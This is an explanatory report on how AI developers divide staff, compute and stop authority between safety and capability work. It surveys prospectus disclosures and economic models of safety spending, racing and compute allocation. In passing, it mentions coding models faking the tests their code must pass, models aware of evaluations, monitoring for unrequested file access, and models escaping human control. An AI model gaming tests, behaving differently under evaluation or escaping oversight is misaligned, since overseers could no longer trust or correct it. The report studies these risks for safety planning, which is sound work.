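# How AI developers allocate staff, compute and decision authority to safety work

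## What AI developers allocate and why the return on safety work is hard to measure

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop large AI models, sell access to them, and use the revenue and their investors' money to develop the next ones. They also fund safety work, which is meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Managers decide how many people to assign to this work, how much processing capacity ("compute") to give them, and whether they may delay a training run or a release. Safety work needs many of the same researchers and machines as capability research, which makes models more capable by training larger ones or finding better training methods. Delaying a release also costs the company sales.

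In a 2026 draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive AI talent and safety, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). It also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and it did not disclose how much it spent on safety research. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so these statements are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. But the difficulty they describe has causes that would affect any developer.

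Safety work includes five main activities. Alignment researchers try to make a model behave as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight, for example by looking for a training method that stops a coding model from faking the tests its code has to pass. Evaluators measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They might have biologists check whether it gives usable help with a dangerous virus. In monitoring, a second model reads the first one's actions as it works and flags problems such as an attempt to open files the task did not require. Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm. A filter might block a request for ransomware, for example. Security staff protect the company's own systems, above all the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere.

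Companies differ in what they count as safety work. Any software company needs security staff, for example, and a developer that counts them as safety staff will report a larger safety effort than a developer with identical teams that does not.

### Staff and compute

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the public version of its prospectus, as cited in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Many people at such companies do no research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Job postings show whom a company wants to hire, which can differ a good deal from whom it employs. The pool of people suited to alignment research is much smaller. They need to know how to train and study large models,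 and capability teams want them too.

AI developers spend more on compute than on staff. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025 on computing and cloud capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published more detailed accounts when they listed their shares. By Epoch AI's reading of those accounts, MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and training and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year. A count of safety researchers therefore leaves out the larger expense, and it doesn't show whether those researchers can run large experiments or have to wait weeks for machine time.

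A developer uses its chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In pretraining, a model predicts each next piece of a huge body of text and other data, and training adjusts its weights after every error. In RL, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a trained model, for customers or inside the company. These operations overlap because RL requires the model to generate many attempts for the grader to score. Denain and Wu (2026) call RL "inference-heavy" for this reason in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

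Safety teams perform the same operations on the same hardware as a developer's other teams. An alignment experiment may retrain a model with reinforcement learning, an evaluation runs the model through thousands of tasks, and a monitor may have to read everything the model produces. Monitoring overhead is the compute used to watch a model's activity, as a share of the compute that the activity itself uses.

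A company also cannot easily end this competition for compute by adding chips from one month to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In the short run, then, using a chip for safety work takes time on it away from capability experiments or paying customers, unless the chip would have been idle.

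A safety experiment usually competes for compute with other experiments, not with the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates that R&D compute, which a company uses for research and training rather than for serving customers, made up roughly half of OpenAI's total in 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's, with wide margins of error. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. A manager could therefore often make room for a safety experiment without taking compute from a final training run.

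A safety share is the fraction of some total that goes to safety work, so interpreting it requires knowing the total. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* gives two such figures from Anthropic for a single sample week in July 2026. Safety work used 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute for the part of that research that AI systems carried out. If a company devoted half its compute to R&D, 6% of its R&D compute would be 3% of all its compute. A share also doesn't show how much the total has grown. Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. One per cent of the later total is about a sixth of the earlier total, so a safety team's share could fall sharply while its compute multiplied.

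### Grades of decision authority

Decision authority, the third resource, comes in grades rather than units. The weakest is the right to advise, which lets a safety team send its findings to the decision-maker, who may ignore them. A right to be consulted obliges the decision-maker to hear the team first, and perhaps to answer in writing. A right to delay lets the team hold a release until, say, a test is complete, although somebody more senior can lift the hold. A veto is stronger still, since the release cannot go ahead until the team agrees. The right to delay is the weakest grade that counts as stop authority, which is the recognised power to delay, block or reverse a training run, an internal use of a model or a release.

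Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the organisation's decisions. A team may have a veto but never use it because it receives the model three days before launch, or because the executive whose product it would block also sets its budget. An adviser whose recommendations the chief executive always follows has more real authority than that team.

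Using the authority to stop a release costs a developer revenue. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. A finance department can roughly estimate the revenue lost for each week of delay, but there is no comparable figure for the harm that the delay might prevent.

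### Why the benefits are diffuse and uncertain

The benefits of safety work are diffuse. One piece of research may slightly reduce many harms, from fraud to the loss of control over a powerful system. If a company publishes a method, its competitors can use it too. The people the method protects may never have been customers of any AI company. The benefit may also arrive years later, when a model exists that needs the method, and by then the manager who funded the work has probably moved on.

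An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's choice that falls on others and so stays out of the company's own accounts. Much of the benefit of safety work, but not all, is an externality. Developers gain some of the benefit themselves because businesses avoid unreliable products. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can grow, and Anthropic wrote in its draft that it expects the market to reward safe systems. That may well be right for harms of moderate size, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Anthropic sought a valuation of about $2 trillion in 2026. If a catastrophe cost more than that, other people would bear the excess, whatever a court decided.

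The return on safety work would be uncertain even if one company received every benefit, because the worst harms are rare and success means that a harm did not happen. If a developer faces a 2% chance of a severe accident each year and safety work halves it, the chance of five years without an accident rises from about 90% to 95%. The most likely record is therefore a clean one with or without the work. An analyst would need more than 2,000 company-years of observation at each level of risk to tell the two rates apart by ordinary statistical standards, and only a handful of companies work at the frontier.

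Developers therefore measure substitutes, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks or the number of security holes that a hired attacker finds. These figures are useful and may come close to measuring the harm from everyday misuse, but they are less closely tied to the harm from rarer dangers. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's warning that models may be aware of its evaluations, which limits what the company can conclude about their safety. They also quote its statement that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training that may stay undiscovered until after release. A method that works on this year's model may also fail on a stronger one. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave investors "no assurance" that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks would succeed.

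Some safety work also makes models more capable, an effect called capability spillover. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings of a model's answers partly to align models with what people want, and it became a standard step in building paid chatbots. Spillover gives companies a commercial reason to fund safety research, but it may also bring forward the stronger models that the research was supposed to prepare for. People can therefore disagree even about whether the research's total effect is good or bad.

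### An example with ten engineers

A manager with ten engineers to assign for a year could have them build a product feature, strengthen security, or do alignment research. In this example, which uses invented figures, each engineer costs $1 million. The feature has a 60% chance of success and would earn $60 million after the cost of serving customers if it succeeded, so its expected gain is $36 million. The security project would lower the chance that someone steals the company's model weights from 2% to 1%. A theft would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales and legal claims, so the project is worth $10 million.

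| | Product feature | Security | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cost | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Compute cost | $5 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Expected gain to the company | $36 million | $10 million | No usable estimate |
| Net result on the spreadsheet | +$21 million | −$1 million | −$20 million, plus an unknown |
| Main effect on outsiders | Value to customers beyond the price | Fewer attacks with a stolen model | Less harm from misaligned models, at any company |

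The feature is the best choice if the developer counts only its own gains and losses. But if a thief would use the stolen model to do $5 billion of damage to other people, the one-point fall in the chance of theft is worth $50 million to them. Counting this externality makes security the best choice by a wide margin, even though the engineers and their work are the same.

This fix is hard to apply to alignment research. Suppose the research costs $20 million and might help prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. To match the feature's net value of $21 million, it would have to lower the chance of that disaster by about one in 24,000. If the true reduction is one in a thousand, the research is worth $1 billion, far more than any of the other options. If it is one in a million, the research is worth $1 million, which is less than it costs even when the benefits to all of society are counted.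 The manager has no test that can distinguish these cases.

The return on product work is also harder to measure than it looks. According to thezvi's account of the filing, Anthropic earned over $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the twelve months to September 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the figure at roughly $14 million in May, probably because it projected recent revenue over a full year. Neither figure measures the value of ten more engineers, since most of the revenue would come in without them. The manager needs the marginal return, which is the gain from one more unit of staff time, money or compute. In safety work, that gain is the resulting reduction in risk. A company with an excellent safety programme may gain little from enlarging it, while a few more people could make a large difference to a poor one.

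### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on these choices, but each covers only part of them. Economic and organisational models use assumptions about risk and competition to derive how much a developer should or will spend on safety. They can show which assumptions matter, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments measure what additional safety work achieves on a particular model and task, which is the closest available approximation of a marginal return. Counts of staff, compute and publications measure the size of the effort, not its effect.

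Company rules set out who has formal authority to stop a training run or a release. Interviews and surveys, along with studies of risk staff at banks and NASA, give better evidence of who holds authority in practice, though banks and NASA differ from AI companies, which limits the comparison. Case reports record what developers did when safety required substantial sacrifices. Some cover pledges, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute, and others cover transfers of staff to safety work in 2026. A pledge is evidence of intention, a company's report of what it did is stronger evidence, and a figure that outsiders could check is stronger still.

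## Economic models of how much a developer should spend on safety

The simplest model of safety spending has one decision-maker and one possible disaster. The decision-maker spends an amount s on safety, which leaves a chance p(s) of a disaster that would cost them L. Their total expected cost is

s + p(s)L

and the best budget is the s that makes this sum smallest. An extra dollar of safety work pays for itself as long as it cuts the expected loss, p(s)L, by more than a dollar. Spending should therefore stop where one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. In symbols, −p′(s)L = 1, where p′(s) is the rate at which the chance of disaster changes with spending. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the best budget is zero.

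L covers only the losses that the decision-maker bears. For a company, these are lost sales, legal claims and lost share value. Economists compare the company's safety budget with that of a "planner", an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's losses. The difference between the two budgets measures how far the externality distorts the company's choice.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures in billions of dollars, that a company spending s on safety faces a probability of disaster p(s) = 0.02e^(−ks). The chance of disaster is 2% without any safety work, and k measures how effective the spending is. Each billion dollars removes about 63% of the remaining risk if k = 1, and just under 10% if k = 0.1. The stopping rule then gives a best budget of ln(0.02kL)/k, or zero if that is negative, where L is the loss from a disaster. In this example, L is 100 for the company and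 10,000 for society as a whole.

| Effectiveness of spending | Company's budget (L = 100) | Planner's budget (L = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.69 | 5.30 |
| k = 0.1 | 0 | 30.0 |
| k = 1 or k = 0.1, equally likely | 0.10 | 23.0 |

With k = 1, the planner counts a loss 100 times as large as the company does but spends less than eight times as much, because the first few billion dollars remove most of the risk. With k = 0.1, the company spends nothing because its first dollar would save it only 20 cents, although the same dollar would save the planner $20.

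Doubt about k lowers the company's budget and raises the planner's. If both knew that k was 0.55, the average of the two possible values, the company would spend $0.17 billion and the planner $8.5 billion. When neither knows whether k is 1 or 0.1, the company spends $0.10 billion and the planner $23.0 billion. The company's first dollar saves $2 if k is 1 and 20 cents if k is 0.1, or $1.10 on average, so the company stops almost at once. After spending $5.30 billion, the planner has little risk left to remove if k is 1. But if k is 0.1, the risk is still about 1.2% and the next dollar saves nearly $12, so the planner keeps spending.

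This result depends on the function chosen for p(s) and on the kind of doubt. With p(s) = 0.02/(1 + ks), the same doubt raises the planner's budget only from about 17 to 24. And if the spending is equally likely to work with k = 1 or to do nothing, the planner spends 4.61, less than the 5.30 it would spend if it were sure that k = 1. Doubt about whether a safety method works can therefore justify spending less or more, depending on whose losses count and on what might be wrong with the method.

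### The Gordon-Loeb ceiling

Companies face a similar choice when they protect their computer systems. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. It uses two families of curves describing how spending lowers the chance of a breach. In both, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

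In the worked example, the expected loss without spending is E = 0.02L. The best budget as a fraction of E is ln(kE)/(kE), which peaks at 1/e (about 37%) when kE equals e (about 2.72). The company with k = 1 is close to the peak, spending 35% of its expected loss of 2 billion. The planner with k = 0.1 spends 15% of its expected loss of 200 billion.

The ceiling holds if each added dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. It also assumes that the company can put a finite figure on the loss and cares only about expected cost. An all-or-nothing project breaks the first condition. Suppose a safety system costs $1.9 billion and removes the whole 2% chance of a $100 billion loss, but only once it is complete. The company should buy it, even though the price is 95% of the $2 billion expected loss.

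Catastrophic AI risk may well fail to meet these conditions. Locking nine of ten routes to a model's weights does little if a thief can use the tenth, and an alignment method may be useless until researchers solve its last problem. Nobody has a reliable figure for the loss, and people may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid an irreversible one. A developer also raises the danger itself by training stronger models, whereas Gordon and Loeb's model treats the threat as fixed. Even if the ceiling holds, it is a share of only those losses that the spender counts. In the example, it is $0.74 billion for the company and $74 billion for the planner, so a company that cites the 37% rule shows only that it isn't spending too much for its shareholders, not that it is spending enough for society.

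### Liability

Liability law can raise the company's L towards the planner's by making the company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company is worth. If the company in the example were worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic hoped to be, and expected to pay up to that amount, its L would be 2,000. It would then spend 3.69 if k = 1, fairly close to the planner's 5.30, and 13.9 if k = 0.1, compared with the planner's 30.0. If the two values of k were equally likely, it would spend 7.1 and the planner 23.0. So even strict liability leaves a large gap if safety work is expensive or its effect is in doubt.

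These figures also overstate the effect of liability, because the calculations behind them depend on courts still functioning after the harm and being able to trace it to one developer. That is plausible for fraud or bad advice, but proof would be much harder for a pandemic started with an AI system's help. Customers can punish a company without a court by leaving, but only if they notice the failure.

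### Racing developers

The basic model has only one company. When there are several, a company that slows down for safety may lose the market to a competitor that does not, and L depends on the other companies' choices as well as its own.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When e is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

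Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit cut, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and if that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. When every team chooses this level, none can do better by changing its choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

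With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but with five teams it is still 60%. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because winning then depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions.

Knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk when teams know no capabilities, not even their own, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each also knows its rival's. A leader that knows its rival's capability cuts safety if the rival is close behind, but can take more precautions if the gap is wide. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less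 likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

In this model, safety is only a disadvantage, and the race has a single winner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of participants in a similar position and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The finding in its title fits the model's mechanism, though participants in a laboratory game do not have a company's lawyers, customers or safety staff.

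Later models add the resources that developers buy. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen and colleagues model racing developers that split the compute they buy between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, higher compute prices make them safer if and only if performance scales faster with compute than safety does. If safety scales faster, higher prices make the race more dangerous. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. A smaller subsidy usually helps if the recipient is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious. A funder who wants to back the most careful company would therefore have to judge from outside how much more careful it is.

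*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds a third use of resources, serving paying customers, from which compute can also be moved to safety.

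Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once there are more than a certain number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example, the winner gains 100 if all goes well, but there is a 60% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 200, whether or not it took part. The winner's expected payoff is 40 − 120 = −80. A firm that stays out while the others race has an expected payoff of −120, so it prefers to join. Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

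More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same cutoff. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can fund safety as well as speed. Limiting compute could then increase the risk of catastrophe. A firm that can credibly commit to going slower also induces its rivals to slow down, which may leave all of them better off. This gives a selfish company a reason to support binding rules on the whole industry, so its public calls for regulation are poor evidence of how much it would spend on safety without such rules.

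Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result about high risk in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms adjust their speed over time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the danger from running ahead of that knowledge is low, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed, and no equilibrium keeps them both at the pace of safety knowledge permanently. High risk rules out racing, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), and hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. The results probably differ largely because the firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues choose once and cannot respond to each other's restraint. If so, the outcome of a dangerous race depends heavily on whether developers can observe one another's progress. Visibility helps in Fudenberg and Koh's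 model, where firms can slow down together, but it makes the race riskier in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which does not allow a joint slowdown.

### Customers who pay for safer models

Competition can also raise safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. These could be, for example, travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The developer first invests in safety training and negotiates its fees. Each agency then decides how much more training to pay for and how much to sell.

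The cost of accidents falls as safety data grows, following a formula mathematically identical to one Gordon and Loeb used. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the agency but not for the industry, so each agency invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, if five agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs fall in proportion to the amount of data, Tsoy's formulas put each agency's target for safety data about 50% above the level best for the industry.

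More competitors don't always bring more safety. Each agency earns less in a crowded market, so it gains less from a better chatbot. In the same example, going from five agencies to ten lowers the target by about a fifth. The developer may make up for this, because its training benefits every customer at once and so is worth more when there are more customers.

The developer, however, may invest too little in safety, because it profits only through the fees it can negotiate, while its customers keep part of the gain. Suppose customers pay by subscription and do some training of their own, the developer captures half of the gain, and the benefit of its data grows with the square root of the amount. The developer then collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. This half of the model is more relevant to what a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic will spend,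 because these companies are in the developer's position.

In Tsoy's main model, the agencies are liable for all accident costs. Higher fines for accidents raise total safety investment but cut profits, and may discourage businesses from using AI. An extension that makes the developer liable gives similar results. A legal minimum level of safety never lowers investment in this model, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

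The race models and Tsoy's model give opposite answers because they make different assumptions about what developers compete for and who suffers from a failure. In the race models, the first developer to finish wins a very large prize, and safety work slows developers down. In Tsoy's model, developers sell to customers continuously, and safety training neither delays the product nor makes it less useful. A developer that neglects safety in Tsoy's model bears the losses from its own accidents, whereas a catastrophe in the race models harms every developer, including the careful ones. A developer in a race therefore gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and remains exposed to other developers' carelessness.

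Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and models only smaller failures that more training data can reduce. The two kinds of model can both be right about the same company. Customer demand may push a developer to spend heavily on stopping a chatbot from insulting people, while a race pushes it to skimp on research into the loss of control over a future system. A large total safety budget could then include very little for the worst risks. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that rivalry can also either hasten or delay releases. A first-mover advantage causes premature releases, more so when the companies' technologies are similar. But a company may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost.

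### How much society should spend

Unlike the models above, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) attempts to put a dollar figure on the planner's budget, for the United States. The economist Charles Jones uses the basic model, with the value of people's remaining lives as the loss. He starts from a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, a risk that arises only once, after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, as US agencies do, which is about 180 times a person's annual consumption. He gives no weight to future generations.

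With these inputs, Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one input at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best budget, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
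| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Risk comes due after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Counting future people equal in number to those alive | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the risk reduction. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The average best budget was 8.1% of GDP. The best budget was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly those with a low risk that spending could barely reduce, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

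One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is about 25 times Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. No developer could pay that much, and under the model, none has a reason to try, because almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

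But spending 15.8% of GDP a year is inconsistent with Jones's own value of a life. Over ten years, that spending adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person at $85,000 a year. It lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch appears to come from the units of time in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

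With both in the same unit, his baseline inputs give a best budget of zero, because removing all of the removable risk is worth about 0.6 years of GDP, and spending a full year of GDP removes only half of that risk. If the other inputs stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are probably too high as well.

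This correction weakens the claim that a 1% risk is enough, but it doesn't show that society should spend nothing at that level of risk. Jones's curve implies that spending 1% of GDP for one year, or about $850 per person, would remove only 0.7% of the removable risk. That seems pessimistic for a field that has received so little money. If the same sum removed 5% of that risk, the benefit would be $2,500 per person, roughly three times the cost.

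### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

An article about Jones's work in the newspaper DT Next called his figures for the risk of extinction "estimates, or guesstimates". There are no past cases of extinction by AI from which to estimate the risk. The best-known survey, which Jones cites, asked more than 2,500 AI researchers, and their median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the question. Their skill at building AI systems does not prove that they can forecast how those systems will affect the world in ten years.

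Jones concedes to Gilson that he cannot name the right amount to spend. He replies that even a 1% risk of everyone dying justifies large sums, so the case for spending requires neither a precise probability nor pessimism. Whether it does depends on how effective the spending is, as the corrected figures show. His simulations are a second reply, because they use ranges instead of single guesses. But the ranges are also guesses, and a reader who thinks the true risk is one in 10,000 will find almost none of the simulations relevant.

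Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports Jones at low probabilities, using a different calculation. It considers a planner who puts the risk at about 1%, an estimate the paper attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and places at the very bottom of the expert range. This planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. However, that figure is what people would pay to eliminate the risk completely, and it doesn't show whether doing so is possible. The benefit is also larger than in Jones's model, because the survivors would live in an economy that AI has made far richer.

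The strongest reply may be that a zero budget also rests on guesses. A company or government that spends nothing acts as if the risk is tiny or safety work hardly reduces it, and it has no better data for either belief. Researchers can at least measure how effective safety work is on a given AI model, so effectiveness is easier to study than the size of the risk. Jones had no such measurements for his economic model, so he chose 50% and tried values from 0% to 99%.

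## Models of where safety compute should come from and when to spend it

In the simplest race models, each developer divides its resources between speed and safety once. A real developer has to keep dividing them as it adds chips, trains stronger models and decides how many customers to serve. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this longer process to ask whether extra compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research, and when the developer should spend it.

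### The parts of Gan's model

The model has one AI lab and a regulator that decides how the lab divides its compute. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

At baseline, the lab spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. If the lab keeps these shares throughout, which Gan calls "full speed", the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

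Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at the pace

φ(F)(xK)^ε

where K is the lab's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research when a model of capability F helps with it, and in the baseline it rises tenfold. The elasticity ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so the pace varies with the square root of research compute. If the lab cuts the research share from 50% to 40%, research compute falls to 0.8 of its former level and the pace falls to √0.8, or about 89%. At that pace, 18 months of work would take 20.1 months. The lab in the model finishes in 19.3, because it reaches the later stages when it has more compute.

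Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

σ(½ + ½√(s/0.05))

where s is the safety share. At the baseline share, half of what the lab learns needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share raises total learning by only about a fifth. Knowledge multiplies the danger by e^(−S). With Gan's σ of 0.086, a 5% share halves the danger at any given level of capability about every eight months, and a 15% share does so in just under six.

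The danger itself is a hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened:

[h(F) + k(F) × pace]e^(−S)

State risk, h(F), builds up each month the lab stays at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to escape control. Step risk, k(F), comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. Slowing research prolongs the lab's exposure to state risk but gives it more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75% for research at full speed, which makes H about 1.39.

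The regulator makes this probability as small as it can within two limits. First, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth. That value grows with the square root of compute and model quality, so each further unit of compute taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Second, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

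The deadline comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes regulations to slow AI development. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if they could not build on American progress. A smaller lead would hardly change Gan's main results, since none of the recommended allocations delays any level of capability by more than 5.5 months.

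### Customers or capability research

Suppose the lab already gives safety 14.8% of its compute, and all of the increase came from customers, who now get 35.2%. The regulator wants to add one more percentage point to safety. If it takes that point from customers too, they lose some service now, but every new model still arrives on time.

If the regulator takes the percentage point from capability research, customers keep their compute but wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its half of the lab's compute. How much they lose by waiting depends on whether the freed chips can serve customers. If all of them can, customers' share jumps from 45% to 95% when the takeoff period ends, so they lose a lot with every month of delay. If the chips are unsuitable, the share stays at 45% and customers lose much less.

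The table converts Gan's results for that extra point into percentages of the services that customers would receive in a full-speed takeoff.

| Source of the extra point | Fall in total hazard, H | Services lost | Fall in H per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

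Taking a percentage point of compute for safety from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because the extra time for learning outweighs the longer exposure. But capability research is the better source only if customers can make little use of the freed compute. Customers are the better source if their share of compute after completion is above 63.5%. Below that, some safety compute should come from capability research as well.

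### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on assumptions that Gan varies one at a time. In most of these cases, safety keeps 5% of compute after completion, so a threshold above 95% means taking compute from capability research sacrifices less, however much customers can use.

| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
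| Research pace is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Value to customers grows with the fourth root of services | 239.9% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

If a lab already devotes most of its compute to capability research, it loses little time by giving up a percentage point, so research becomes a better source of safety compute. Research is also a better source when much of the learning about safety needs only time. But if safety research is unproductive, slowing capability research mostly prolongs exposure to danger. Customers become a worse source when they have already given up a lot of compute.

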